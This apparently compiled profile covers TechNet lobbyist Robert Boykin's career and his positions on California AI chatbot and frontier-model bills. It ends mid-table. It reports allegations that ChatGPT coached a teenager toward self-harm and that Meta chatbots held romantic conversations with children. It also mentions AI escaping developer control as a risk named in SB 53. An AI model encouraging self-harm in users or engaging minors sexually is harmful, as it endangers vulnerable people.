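# Robert Boykin, TechNet's executive director for California and the Southwest

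## TechNet and its California and Southwest post

Robert Boykin has led state lobbying in California for TechNet, a US trade association of technology companies, since March 2025. Many of the largest AI developers are based in California, and its legislators have written some of the first American laws aimed at them, so industry lobbyists in Sacramento, the state capital, get an early say in what those laws require. As executive director for California and the Southwest, Boykin also covers Arizona, Nevada and Hawaii.

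### The association and its regions

TechNet was founded in 1997 and lobbies Congress and the states. It calls itself a bipartisan network of chief executives and senior executives, but its members are companies. It reported nearly 70 members in late 2016. In June 2018 it reported 85 (TechNet, 2018), and in an April 2026 letter to a California legislator it reported more than 100, with five million employees among them (TechNet, 2026).

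TechNet's membership is broad enough that almost any technology bill affects at least one member. Its member list from around the start of 2017 included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Facebook, Oracle, Uber, Airbnb, the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins, the fuel cell maker Bloom Energy and the stock exchange Nasdaq. Argo AI, a self-driving car company where Boykin later worked, joined in June 2019, according to TechNet (2019). In April 2026, TechNet (2026) announced new members including the self-driving truck developer Waabi and the AI startup Reflection.

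TechNet runs its state lobbying as a separate "50-state" programme, with an executive director for each region. When it announced Boykin's appointment, TechNet set out eight regions, which between them take in every state:

| Region | Director's base | States and territories |
|---|---|---|
| California and the Southwest | Sacramento | California, Arizona, Hawaii, Nevada |
| Colorado and the Central U.S. | Denver | Colorado, Iowa, Kansas, Missouri, Nebraska, Utah, Wyoming |
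| Florida and the Southeast | Tallahassee | Florida, Alabama, Georgia, Kentucky, South Carolina, Tennessee |
| Illinois and the Midwest | Chicago | Illinois, Indiana, Michigan, Minnesota, Ohio, Wisconsin |
| Massachusetts and the Northeast | Boston | Massachusetts, Connecticut, Maine, New Hampshire, New York, Rhode Island, Vermont |
| Pennsylvania and the Mid-Atlantic | Harrisburg | Pennsylvania, Delaware, Maryland, New Jersey, North Carolina, Virginia, West Virginia, Washington, D.C. |
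| Texas and the South | Austin | Texas, Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico, Oklahoma, Puerto Rico |
| Washington and the Northwest | Olympia | Washington, Alaska, Idaho, Montana, North Dakota, Oregon, South Dakota |

Boykin's region has the fewest states. It also has California, the most populous state in the country.

The regional directors work under David Edmonson, TechNet's senior vice president for state policy. When Boykin joined, Edmonson said TechNet was already tracking more than 2,600 bills introduced across the country that year.

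### What the job involves

Boykin oversees "state advocacy and political activities" in the four states, according to his staff page (TechNet, *Robert Boykin*). His predecessor, Dylan Hoffman, was responsible for issue advocacy, government affairs, policy analysis, events, political fundraising, membership relations and coalition building (TechNet, *Dylan Hoffman*). Most of these duties have probably carried over to Boykin, since the core of the job has changed little in fifteen years. When TechNet (2011) hired a director for California alone, it made her responsible for legislative advocacy, political operations and member relations.

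Advocacy here means lobbying, and lobbyists in Sacramento are usually called legislative advocates. CalMatters' *Tech Net*, a page in the nonprofit newsroom's database on the California Legislature, links the association to a political action committee, which collects donations and spends them on election campaigns.

The rest of the work is managing relations with member companies. According to TechNet, each regional director leads a state policy committee, and the programme also arranges meetings between members and officials. Member companies can strongly influence this work. In 2011, for example, Oracle's director of state government affairs chaired TechNet's California policy committee. A letter signed by Boykin is therefore good evidence of TechNet's position but much weaker evidence of his own views.

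### How a bill moves, and where a lobbyist can act

A new bill in California's legislature goes first to a policy committee that specialises in its subject. Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal wrote AB 1700, a 2026 bill, to create a state e-Safety Commission that would draw up guidelines on children's safety online. It went to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, chaired by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. "AB" marks a bill that began in the Assembly, the larger of the state's two houses, and "SB" marks one that began in the Senate.

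A lobbyist's first formal move is usually a letter to that committee. Boykin signed TechNet's on April 6, 2026, and representatives of the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer and Communications Industry Association signed below him. It is a coalition letter, which one group drafts and others sign. The subject line includes the word "OPPOSE" in capitals. The groups praise the bill's aim, set out their objections and offer further talks with the author. Timing matters because, before the hearing, committee staff write an analysis of each bill that lists its supporters and opponents, and busy legislators may read little else.

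Many letters take a softer position than the one on AB 1700. "Oppose unless amended" means that a group will oppose a bill unless its author makes the changes named in the letter. The position is a starting point for negotiation. An author who accepts the changes can expect the group to withdraw its opposition, though it will more often become neutral than support the bill. A count of a bill's opponents is therefore misleading, because it combines groups that want to defeat the bill with those that only want a clause removed.

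The bill then goes to a hearing, where its author presents it and each side usually gets two main witnesses, with about two minutes each. Other speakers may give only their name, employer and position on the bill. Two minutes is too short to explain anything complicated, so lobbyists do most of their persuading earlier, in meetings with legislators and their staff. Hearing days can still be hectic. According to CalMatters, Hoffman, who then held Boykin's job, testified on eight bills on July 2, 2024, seven before the Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee and one before a Judiciary Committee. Another lobbyist, Jason Schmelzer, spoke for TechNet on a ninth that day.

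Lobbyists can change a bill most through amendments, short of defeating it. They cannot amend it themselves, but they can draft wording and offer it to the bill's author, or persuade the committee chair to require a change before the committee approves the bill. A definition may determine which companies a law covers, and a few words on enforcement may determine whether individuals can sue those companies or only the state can.

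A bill that clears its policy committee goes to the Appropriations Committee if it would cost the state money, as a new commission would. The committee holds costly bills on its "suspense file" and decides them in batches, killing some without debating each one. Surviving bills go to the full house, where most need 41 of 80 votes in the Assembly or 21 of 40 in the Senate. Lobbyists cannot speak in the chamber, so they count votes and send members short notes called floor alerts.

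The bill then goes through the same sequence in the other house. If that house amends it, the first house has to agree to the changes. The final text must be public for 72 hours before the last vote, but bills can still be contested late in the session. Hoffman testified on SB 918, a bill on how online companies respond to police search warrants, on July 2, 2024. He testified again before a Public Safety Committee on August 29, two days before the session closed.

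In practice, the governor has the final say. He can sign a bill, veto it or let it become law without his signature. He has about a month to decide on the many bills that pass in the final days. Opponents who lost in both houses then write to him to request a veto. The Legislature can override a veto by a two-thirds vote of each house, but it has not done so in more than forty years.

TechNet has had mixed results when bills reach the governor. According to CalMatters, it opposed both SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of the largest AI models, and SB 976, a bill from the same year on addictive social media feeds for children. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 976. Of ten 2024 bills for which CalMatters shows its position, TechNet supported four, including one to set up a working group on AI in public schools.

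### Earlier holders and a shrinking territory

In 2011 TechNet hired Eve Grossman-Bukowski from the Port of Oakland, where she had run government affairs since 2000. By 2014 the job also covered neighbouring states. Andrea Deveau became executive director for California and the Southwest in March of that year, according to Cabrey's *TechNet Promotes Andrea Deveau to Vice President*. She had previously spent more than 13 years at the energy supplier Direct Energy. She still held the post on November 14, 2016, when TechNet (2016) named her among its regional directors, and TechNet promoted her to run the whole state programme a month later.

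Laura Bennett replaced her, according to GovTech's *Tech Industry Group Names Executive Director for California*. Bennett had worked at Verizon for 12 years, most recently managing its state government affairs. She was appointed around the start of 2017, judging by TechNet's *Media* page, which placed the appointment shortly before an immigration statement that TechNet (2017) dated January 30.

TechNet named Courtney Jensen to the post next, on October 4, 2018. It gave her first day as October 29 but did not describe her earlier career. She was still speaking for the association in California a year later, when TechNet (2019) published her comments on the state's new privacy law.

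Cameron Demetre's appointment is harder to date. He was promoted from deputy, and had earlier worked as a legislative director in the Assembly and at the state finance department. He served in the department under Newsom, who took office in January 2019, and TechNet said he had joined the association more than a year and a half before his promotion. The promotion therefore cannot have come before the middle of 2020. Dylan Hoffman succeeded him, probably in late 2021, since TechNet's announcement mentioned its work in "2022 and beyond". Hoffman, a lawyer, had lobbied in California for the Internet Association, another trade group, and before that had worked for two members of the Assembly.

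The kind of person TechNet hires for the post seems to have changed over these years. Deveau and Bennett came from companies, while Demetre, Hoffman and Boykin had all worked on the Assembly's staff, Boykin for more than ten years.

The territory also shrank. Bennett, Jensen and Demetre each had seven states: California, Arizona, Colorado, Hawaii, Nevada, New Mexico and Utah. Hoffman started with six, without Colorado, which by November 2023 was the lead state of a Central region with its own director in Denver. Boykin received California, Arizona, Hawaii and Nevada, after Utah had moved to the Central region and New Mexico to the region that TechNet runs from Texas.

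These changes do not look like a demotion for the California post. TechNet had four regional directors at the start of 2017, seven in late 2023 and eight when Boykin arrived, and it redrew its regional boundaries as it added regions. Boykin covers fewer state capitals than any of his recent predecessors, which leaves him more time for Sacramento.

### The team in Sacramento

Boykin's deputy, Jose Torres, already held the job when Boykin arrived. TechNet (2023) announced Torres's hiring on November 2, 2023, and he began five days later, reporting to Hoffman. TechNet initially assigned him the same six states as Hoffman. According to TechNet's *Jose Torres*, he now covers the same four as Boykin. Torres came from Health Access California, a nonprofit that lobbies for patients and consumers. It often takes the opposite side on bills from Boykin's previous employer, the trade association of the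 state's health insurers.

In January 2026 TechNet added a third person, Robyn Hines, as its first California director of strategic affairs. She had been a senior director of state government affairs at Microsoft, responsible for California and 18 other states. TechNet said she would work closely with Boykin and Torres to build coalitions, plan communications and maintain long-term relationships with lawmakers and regulators. It described the aim as "year-round influence in Sacramento", which suggests the work continues when the Legislature is not in session.

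## Boykin's career before TechNet and his appointment

Boykin worked for the California State Assembly for more than ten years, then for a self-driving car company and a health insurers' trade association. Almost everything known about these jobs comes from TechNet, which listed them when it hired him. The only date it gave was his first day at TechNet, March 17. The other dates below are inferences, mostly from when the legislators he worked for held office and when the car company closed.

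| Job | Employer | Inferred dates |
|---|---|---|
| Sergeant-at-Arms and Special Services department | California State Assembly | Started by 2012 |
| Executive assistant and scheduler | Assemblymember Susan Bonilla | Within December 2010 to November 2016 |
| Chief of staff | Assemblymember Jose Medina | Within December 2012 to October 2022 |
| Government relations manager | Argo AI | Within late 2016 to October 2022 |
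| Legislative advocate | California Association of Health Plans | From between July 2022 and January 2023 until early 2025 |

### Ten years in the Assembly

Boykin was a first-generation college student at San Jose State University, a public university in Silicon Valley, where he earned a Bachelor of Science in human resource management. TechNet did not give the year he graduated.

Boykin began his career in the Assembly's Sergeant-at-Arms and Special Services department. Sergeants keep order in the chamber and at committee hearings, and control access to the floor. The work puts a new employee in daily contact with members and their staff, though it has little to do with the content of bills. TechNet did not describe Boykin's duties there.

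He later became executive assistant and scheduler to Susan Bonilla, a Democrat and former high school English teacher from Concord, east of San Francisco. A scheduler keeps a legislator's calendar and handles meeting requests, including those from lobbyists.

Bonilla won her seat in 2010. *The Assembly List of Members, Officers, Committees and the Rules* (Wilson, Ebbert and Delight, 2013), the official handbook, lists her on the committees for the budget, health, insurance, and utilities and commerce. She also chaired a budget subcommittee on education. By December 2014 she chaired Business and Professions, according to CalChamber Alert's *Assembly Names Committee Leaders* (2014). That committee's work includes occupational licensing. Her last session was probably 2015–16, because California Target Book's *Timothy Grayson* shows Grayson representing her district, the 14th, from the following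 session. Boykin's time with her must fall within those six years.

Boykin's next known employer was Jose Medina, a Democrat and former high school teacher from Riverside, in Southern California. Medina served in the Assembly from 2012 to 2022, according to Vote Smart, a voter information site. He won his first election in November 2012, so Boykin cannot have joined his Assembly staff before that December.

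A chief of staff runs a legislator's office. The job normally includes advising the member on bills and votes and hiring and supervising the other staff, for which a degree in human resources is of some use. It can also include policy work, and in Gonzalez's office the chief of staff covers two subjects, public employment and retirement, and ageing and long-term care. The post is far more senior than a scheduler's, as current pay shows. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Staff Salaries* (2026) lists one chief of staff at $11,837 a month and an employee who combines scheduling with legislative work at $6,149.

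Boykin may have held other jobs between the two. TechNet's staff page introduces his Assembly posts with the word "including", so the list may be incomplete.

Medina's committee work was mainly on the economy and education. He chaired the Committee on Jobs, Economic Development, and the Economy early in his Assembly career, according to Hispanic Lifestyle's *Spotlight*, and told the magazine he was "especially proud" of the role. He later chaired the Higher Education Committee. CSG West's *Jose Medina* credits him with AB 101, which made California the first state to require ethnic studies for high school graduation, and with $25 million in ongoing funding for the medical school at the University of California, Riverside. It is not known how much Boykin contributed to any of this.

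Boykin did not run the office for all ten years. FastDemocracy's *Jose Medina*, an undated page on a bill-tracking site, names Cesar Gomez as chief of staff. ACSA's *Assembly Districts by Region*, a contact list from the state's association of school administrators, names someone else as Medina's scheduler in August 2017. Boykin could have been chief of staff by then, but the list is weak evidence because it names nobody in that post.

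Neither Bonilla nor Medina chaired the Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, which handles many of the technology bills Boykin now works on, and both had left the Assembly by the time he joined TechNet. Any advantage he has from working for them probably comes more from knowing how legislative offices work and knowing colleagues who stayed than from access to his former employers.

### Argo AI

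Boykin's first job outside the Assembly was government relations manager at Argo AI, which developed a self-driving system for carmakers to put in their vehicles. In 2020 the company had about 1,000 employees, headquarters in Pittsburgh and a California office in Palo Alto, according to the company description in *Argo AI*, an exhibitor page from the programming conference CppCon.

Government relations managers follow proposed laws and rules and make their employer's case to the officials who write them. In California, a self-driving car company deals with the Legislature as well as the Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits to test on public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services. TechNet did not say which states or agencies Boykin dealt with.

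Argo AI was still expanding in early 2022. In February, James reported that the company had opened an engineering office in Los Angeles (*Argo AI taps Caltech principal scientist to lead new Los Angeles office*, 2022). The company shut down that October, after Ford and Volkswagen, its main backers, stopped funding it.

Because Boykin went on to work at Argo AI, he must have left the Assembly between late 2016, when the company was founded, and October 2022, when it closed. He had spent more than ten years in the Assembly, so he must have started there by 2012.

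Argo AI joined TechNet in June 2019, so Boykin may have dealt with the association as an Argo employee before he worked for it. TechNet did not mention any such contact when it hired him.

### Lobbying for health insurers

Boykin then became a legislative advocate, or lobbyist, for the California Association of Health Plans (CAHP), which represents health insurers. CAHP announced that he would "help guide" its advocacy at the State Capitol. This job is the only part of his earlier career that an employer other than TechNet confirms.

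Boykin probably joined CAHP between July 2022 and January 2023 and stayed for two to three years. CAHP's news list runs from newest to oldest, and his hiring appears above a July 2022 notice on the preliminary 2023 rates of Covered California, the state's health insurance marketplace, and below a response to the governor's January 2023 budget. Argo AI closed during the same period. He may have lost his job there because of the closure, but he could also have left a few months earlier.

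The California Association of Health Plans (CAHP) says it aims to maintain conditions in which its members can offer Californians "choice and flexibility". Much of its lobbying concerns money. In 2023, while Boykin worked there, it praised an Assembly committee for passing a tax on managed care organisations, which include its own members. The proposal dedicated the revenue to Medi-Cal, the state's public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Health plans may support a tax on themselves if the revenue funds a programme that pays them. By May 2026, after Boykin had left, CAHP was warning that a new proposal for the tax would add $1.5 billion to the cost of coverage.

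CAHP did not name the bills assigned to Boykin, so his part in the 2023 tax is unknown. His CAHP job was closer to his present one than his work at Argo AI had been, because a trade association's lobbyist represents competing members instead of one employer. The lobbyist has to find a position they can all accept, then defend it in public under the association's name.

The California Association of Health Plans (CAHP) hired another legislative advocate, Kassidy Heckmann, in October 2025, seven months after Boykin started at TechNet. It did not say whether she was replacing him. In *CAHP Names New Legislative Advocate* (2025), the association's chief executive, Charles Bacchi, praised her years as a legislative director in the Capitol and her experience in health care advocacy. Boykin had also worked in the Legislature before lobbying for CAHP.

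### The appointment

TechNet announced Boykin's appointment shortly before his first day, March 17, but its release does not include the year. It was almost certainly 2025. His predecessor, Dylan Hoffman, was still testifying for TechNet on August 29, 2024, according to CalMatters, and a copy of TechNet's regional page saved in September 2025 lists Boykin in the post. The only March 17 between those dates was a Monday, a likely day to start a job.

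Linda Moore, TechNet's chief executive, said Boykin's "extensive experience and strong relationships" would help the association deliver results for its members. David Edmonson, who runs its state lobbying, also emphasised Boykin's experience in California and called the legislative environment "unprecedented". TechNet was tracking more than 2,600 bills nationwide, though not necessarily opposing them, and Edmonson did not say how many came from Boykin's four states.

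In his own brief statement, Boykin said "there is no question that TechNet is the leader in state advocacy" and that he looked forward to representing its members at a "critical time for American tech". He did not mention AI or any particular bill. Communications staff often draft or edit such quotations, so this one is weak evidence of what he thought of the policies he would lobby on.

### The qualifications TechNet stresses

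TechNet's release and staff page describe the same career, with small differences. The release lists Boykin as Bonilla's "Executive Assistant and Scheduler", while the staff page lists him only as "Scheduler". The release also makes clear that he started in the Sergeant-at-Arms department. Neither gives dates for his earlier jobs.

On its staff page, TechNet writes that Boykin understands the legislative process, can handle several projects under tight deadlines, and has analytical, writing and organisational skills. It also stresses his ability to manage relationships with legislative staff, lobbyists, constituents and committee consultants (the specialists who analyse bills). These are mostly the skills of someone who has run a legislator's office. Dealing with constituents, for example, is routine for a chief of staff but a small part of a trade association's work.

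TechNet does not claim that Boykin has technical expertise. His only technology employer before TechNet was Argo AI, where he worked in government relations. Hoffman had a more specialised background. He had already lobbied for another technology trade group, and his Assembly jobs, as TechNet lists them, were legislative aide and legislative director, which both involve working directly on bills. Boykin worked in the Assembly for longer, and his first jobs there dealt with running the house and a member's office.

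TechNet's member companies can partly make up for this gap in Boykin's background, because they employ engineers and lawyers who can explain how a product works or what a clause would require. As the association's lobbyist, he has to know which objections matter to a committee and whom to approach about them. But his career gives little reason to treat the technical claims he makes in letters or at hearings as his own expert judgement.

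### Checking the account

Web searches on Boykin's Assembly and Argo AI jobs turn up only TechNet's version. There is no particular reason to doubt it, since legislators' offices would probably notice a false claim about a former chief of staff, and a lobbyist depends on their trust. But TechNet wrote both accounts to introduce a new employee, and it had no need to mention gaps in his employment or jobs he held briefly.

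Official records could settle some of the dates. The California State Assembly publishes its employees' names, titles, offices and pay, and similar lists from Boykin's years there would show when he worked for each member. California also requires lobbyists to register with the Secretary of State. Those filings should show when he registered for CAHP and whether he did enough direct lobbying at Argo AI to have to register there too.

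## Bills on children and AI chatbots

Boykin's best-documented statements about AI concern children's use of chatbots. Three and a half months after joining TechNet, he wrote to legislators about SB 243, a 2025 bill on companion chatbots, which are AI systems that simulate a sustained, humanlike relationship with the user. TechNet also opposed a stricter bill that year, AB 1064, and objected to two follow-up bills in 2026. It usually argued that a bill's aim was good but its wording would cover the wrong products or leave companies unsure what to do.

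### SB 243 and the definition of a companion chatbot

Senator Steve Padilla, a Democrat from San Diego, wrote SB 243 after the suicide of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who had become attached to a chatbot on Character.AI. According to PYMNTS's *California Advances Bill Regulating AI Companions Amid Concerns Over Mental Health Issues*, the early July 2025 version of the bill required operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human. It also banned reward systems that encourage compulsive use and required regular outside audits with public results.

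The bill covered any system that gave adaptive, humanlike responses and was "capable of meeting a user's social needs". In a letter of July 1, Boykin called several elements of this definition vague, and asked whether a model that helps someone practise with a mock interview would be meeting a social need. When asked about the industry's objections, Padilla said the companies were the ones being too broad.

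Boykin made the same case in person on July 15, before the Assembly Judiciary Committee. He said TechNet completely agreed with the intent of the bill, but that the bill's definitions were "far too broad" and covered many general-purpose systems. He gave the example of Google's Gemini, which can hold a humanlike conversation, and said the bill could also apply to educational software. He called the remedies "overly punitive", according to the Daily Journal's *Lawmakers advance AI, online safety bills amid free speech concerns* (2025).

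Those remedies included a private right of action, which lets individuals as well as the state sue over a violation. Padilla admitted to the committee that California's courts were "on the verge of collapse", but said this harm needed its own remedy. The committee passed the bill 7–0.

Before the final votes in September, the Assembly exempted some products from the bill, removed the outside audits and delayed enforcement, according to the Daily Journal's *Tech groups ask Newsom to veto child chatbot restriction bills* (2025). TechNet still opposed the bill, arguing that its definition continued to cover general-purpose models even though people are much less likely to be confused about whether those are bots. A director at the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) said she believed TechNet would ask Governor Newsom for a veto. TechNet did not answer the newspaper's questions,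 and it is unclear whether it asked for one.

Newsom signed SB 243 on October 13, 2025. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis of a later bill, the law requires every operator to publish a protocol on suicide and self-harm and to disclose that its chatbot is AI if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them every three hours to take a break and must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

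Boykin was right about Gemini. Legislative staff wrote in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026) that general-purpose models such as Gemini and ChatGPT can be companion chatbots under the law. The law was arguably meant to be that broad. By September, the bill's supporters were citing Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide in April and whose parents had sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT coached him on self-harm. A law limited to products sold as companions would not have covered his case.

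The mock interview is a better objection, which the enacted text partly addresses. The definition refers to humanlike features and to sustaining a relationship across many interactions, so it probably doesn't cover a tool for a single practice interview. It probably does cover an assistant that remembers earlier conversations, even if the user only wants help with an essay. The committee's list of exemptions includes customer service, internal productivity tools, video game characters and standalone voice devices, but not educational software, Boykin's other example.

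The broad definition probably placed little burden on most companies in 2025, because the duties were light. Its breadth would matter more if a later law attached heavier duties to the same definition.

### AB 1064 and the "foreseeably capable" test

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1064, the Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act, went much further. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy nonprofit, sponsored the bill. As introduced, it would have required developers to classify their systems by potential harm to children, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight*. Bauer-Kahan narrowed it several times, partly to accommodate the industry. In July 2025 she agreed to delete some of its limits on training AI with children's personal information, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

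The final version barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of certain conduct, according to GovTech's *Child-Safety Chatbot Bill Clears Senate*. That conduct included encouraging self-harm or violence, engaging in sexually explicit exchanges, and putting the user's beliefs above factual accuracy or the child's safety.

SB 243 requires operators to have a protocol and take reasonable measures. Under AB 1064, compliance would have depended on what the chatbot might foreseeably do, so safeguards that made a prohibited answer rare might not have been enough. Language models give varied answers and users can coax them into prohibited ones, so few companies could honestly have ruled out every item on the list. A court might have read "foreseeably" more leniently, but the bill did not become law.

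Boykin played a secondary role in the industry's opposition to AB 1064. Aodhan Downey of CCIA spoke against the bill at a Senate hearing on July 15, the same day Boykin testified on SB 243 in the Assembly. CCIA also drafted a coalition letter to the Senate Appropriations Committee, *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan) Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids* (2025), which listed Boykin as TechNet's representative among five organisations. He lent TechNet's name to the letter's arguments, but there is no sign that he wrote them.

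The letter's main example was a technical support chatbot with a name and a friendly manner. It remembers the customer's last problem, and its politeness could arguably meet a social need. On that reading, the groups argued, the bill could cover nearly any chatbot and keep minors away from AI tools altogether. They also objected to the word "foreseeably", because companies can foresee that some children will pose as adults and would therefore have to check everyone's age or keep the product out of California.

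The groups' estimate of the cost to the state is much weaker. Their worst case, $2.7 billion to $40 billion a year in lost tax revenue, assumes that AB 1064, a bill about children, would effectively ban or severely restrict most practical uses of AI, and that California would therefore miss most of AI's economic benefits.

Amendments then addressed much of the groups' objection to the definition. The groups had asked for at least an exemption for customer service chatbots. The final bill exempted these, as well as products marketed as efficiency tools and systems that businesses use internally. It also replaced "social needs" with a test of whether the system "simulates a sustained humanlike relationship", and described the features that would count, such as asking unprompted questions about emotions. By September the stronger complaint was about the test itself. According to Axios, critics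 also said the accuracy requirement would leave companies and regulators to decide what is true.

TechNet launched an advertising campaign against the bill that month. It mentioned the campaign in October but did not disclose the cost. For context, CalMatters put technology companies' political spending in 2025 at $39 million, which does not include TechNet's spending.

Newsom vetoed AB 1064 on October 13, the day he signed SB 243. In a TechNet statement, Boykin thanked him for his "thoughtful consideration". Boykin said TechNet shared the bill's goal, but that the bill would not have achieved it and would have threatened students' access to AI learning tools, "potentially life-saving medical treatments" and crisis response. He said TechNet wanted to work with the governor on "a more balanced approach".

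Boykin's point about learning tools is plausible. A general assistant that remembers a pupil could have fallen under the bill, and its maker might have shut minors out instead of trying to pass the bill's test. It is harder to see how the bill would have blocked medical treatments, since the final version regulated chatbots that simulate a relationship, and Boykin did not name a treatment it would have blocked. Downey had made a similar claim about children's health care in July, when the bill also restricted AI that assesses a child's emotional state. Even that version had an exception for medical settings with a parent's consent.

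Common Sense Media blamed the industry, describing a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign" in its statement *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025). James Steyer, the group's chief executive, said Newsom had clearly been under tremendous pressure. The statement did not break down the spending or name TechNet.

Newsom gave other reasons in his veto message. He called the interactions that the bill targeted "abhorrent", but wrote that its restrictions were so broad that they might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. He thought adolescents needed to learn to use AI safely, and promised to work on a new bill in 2026 that would build on SB 243. Bauer-Kahan replied that AB 1064 would still have allowed educational tools and other safe uses.

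His main reason is close to what the coalition wrote in August. The public record does not show whether the industry persuaded him or he came to the same view from reading the bill. Pressure alone is a poor explanation, though, because on the same day he signed a chatbot bill that TechNet had also opposed.

### SB 300 and strict liability

After SB 243 became law, TechNet began defending it against changes. The law required operators to "institute reasonable measures to prevent" chatbots from producing sexually explicit material in visual form for minors. Padilla's next bill, SB 300, replaced this with a duty to prevent it, dropped the word "visual" and added "facilitating the exchange of" the material.

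On January 9, 2026, Boykin signed TechNet's letter of opposition, *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026), which the California Chamber of Commerce and CCIA joined. He wrote that SB 243 had taken effect only that month, so nobody had yet seen how it worked, and that there were "no clear gaps" for the new wording to fill. His main legal argument was that the private right of action, combined with a flat duty to prevent, would create a "de facto strict liability regime", in which a company can be liable without having been careless. One bad answer could lead to a lawsuit whatever safeguards the operator had in place.

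The first claim is weak given the text of SB 243, which covered explicit images and chatbots directly telling a minor to engage in sexual conduct, but not other written sexual conversation. The omission mattered because, according to reporting cited in the Senate committee's analysis, Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children.

Boykin had a point about liability, and Assembly committee staff largely accepted his reading. They wrote that operators would be liable for sexually explicit content "regardless of the measures they take". But they drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that significant liability under the new wording would raise serious questions about whether the products were safe for minors. A plaintiff would still have to show an injury, so liability would be somewhat less strict than the letter implied.

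TechNet got no changes in the bill's first six months. The Senate passed it 38–0 on January 26, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Senate Approves Limits on AI-Generated Sexual Content* (2026). The Assembly committee was still considering the January 5 text on July 1.

### SB 1119

The bill Newsom had promised took longer. Common Sense Media first joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure on chatbots, then put it on hold after other child safety groups criticised its content and the decision to bypass the Legislature. Padilla's SB 1119 and a parallel Assembly bill, AB 2023, built on that proposal.

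SB 1119 required operators to assess and reduce risks to children and build in protections, with independent audits to check compliance. It did not revive AB 1064's test. Some child safety groups wanted a tougher bill, and two of them asked for language from a New York bill that drew on AB 1064.

The industry's tone was softer this time. The California Chamber of Commerce's April 2026 coalition letter, *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), called the bill "an important step in the right direction" and took an "oppose unless amended" position. TechNet took the same position in a separate letter, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) quotes at length. The committee did not say who signed the letter, and Boykin has no known testimony or public statement on the bill.

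TechNet's first complaint was that the bill conflicted with SB 243. The two had different rules for reminders to minors, responses to suicidal users and sexual content. The rules mostly overlapped, and an operator could often satisfy both by following the stricter one, but working out which was stricter would take lawyers and time. The committee suggested that Padilla align the two laws. The version the Assembly passed on August 31 also amended the section of SB 243 that contains these duties, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026), so TechNet probably got at least some of what it wanted on this point.

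TechNet's objection to the default settings repeated Boykin's argument from 2025. SB 1119 used SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, and much more now depended on that definition. By default, a child could spend no more than an hour on one conversation and two hours a day in total, and the chatbot could not carry memories from one conversation to the next. TechNet argued that such rules also had to suit a 17-year-old using a general assistant for schoolwork. This is the strongest argument for its complaint about breadth, although parents could change the defaults. The July version exempted colleges that offer chatbots only for educational use and employers that offer them only to staff, but had no similar exemption for high schools.

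TechNet also opposed the audits, which it said legislators had removed from SB 243 after the industry explained the cost and the risk to confidential information. It objected as well to a private right of action that would give people a way to sue beyond the one in SB 243.

Newsom signed the bill on September 10, 2026, as Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine. OpenAI supported it, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). TechNet lost on the main points. The law keeps default time limits and allows a child who suffers actual harm, or a parent acting for the child, to sue. None of the session's other AI and privacy bills created such a right, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) describe it in *California Leads the Way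 With New Slate of AI Bills* as the only law in the country that requires both a comprehensive risk assessment for child users and independent child safety audits.

Newsom signed a second bill amending SB 243 the same day. It may have been SB 300, though AB 2023 is another candidate.

Under Adam's Law, the old dispute over definitions also affects adults. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that operators have to determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors. Since the definition can cover general-purpose assistants, an adult who uses one for work may have to go through an age check.

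## Frontier AI, online platforms and software taxes

In 2025 TechNet also lobbied on SB 53, California's law on frontier models, the largest and most capable AI models. A legislative analysis quotes TechNet's arguments at length but credits them to TechNet and two other groups, not to Boykin. He did sign letters against two other bills, one on threats and hate on social media and one on a new state body for children's online safety.

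### SB 53 and the September amendments

SB 53 was the second attempt by Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, to regulate frontier models. His first, SB 1047, would have required developers to hire outside auditors, to be able to shut a model down, and to hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. TechNet opposed that bill in 2024, before Boykin joined. Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it applied strict rules to large models even when people used them for basic tasks. He then asked a group of experts to propose a better approach.

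SB 53 follows parts of the group's June 2025 report and relies mostly on disclosure. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the September 5 text, which defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Frontier developers with annual revenue over $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

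The bill requires every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident puts lives in immediate danger. It also protects employees who work on these risks and report them.

SB 53 sets no minimum standard for a framework's quality. A company could comply with a weak one, although the state can fine companies that break their own published frameworks.

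An earlier analysis by the same committee shows that the bill was tougher in July (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025)). The committee said later amendments narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns, but it did not credit any one group with the amendments.

| Provision | Before the amendments | After the amendments |
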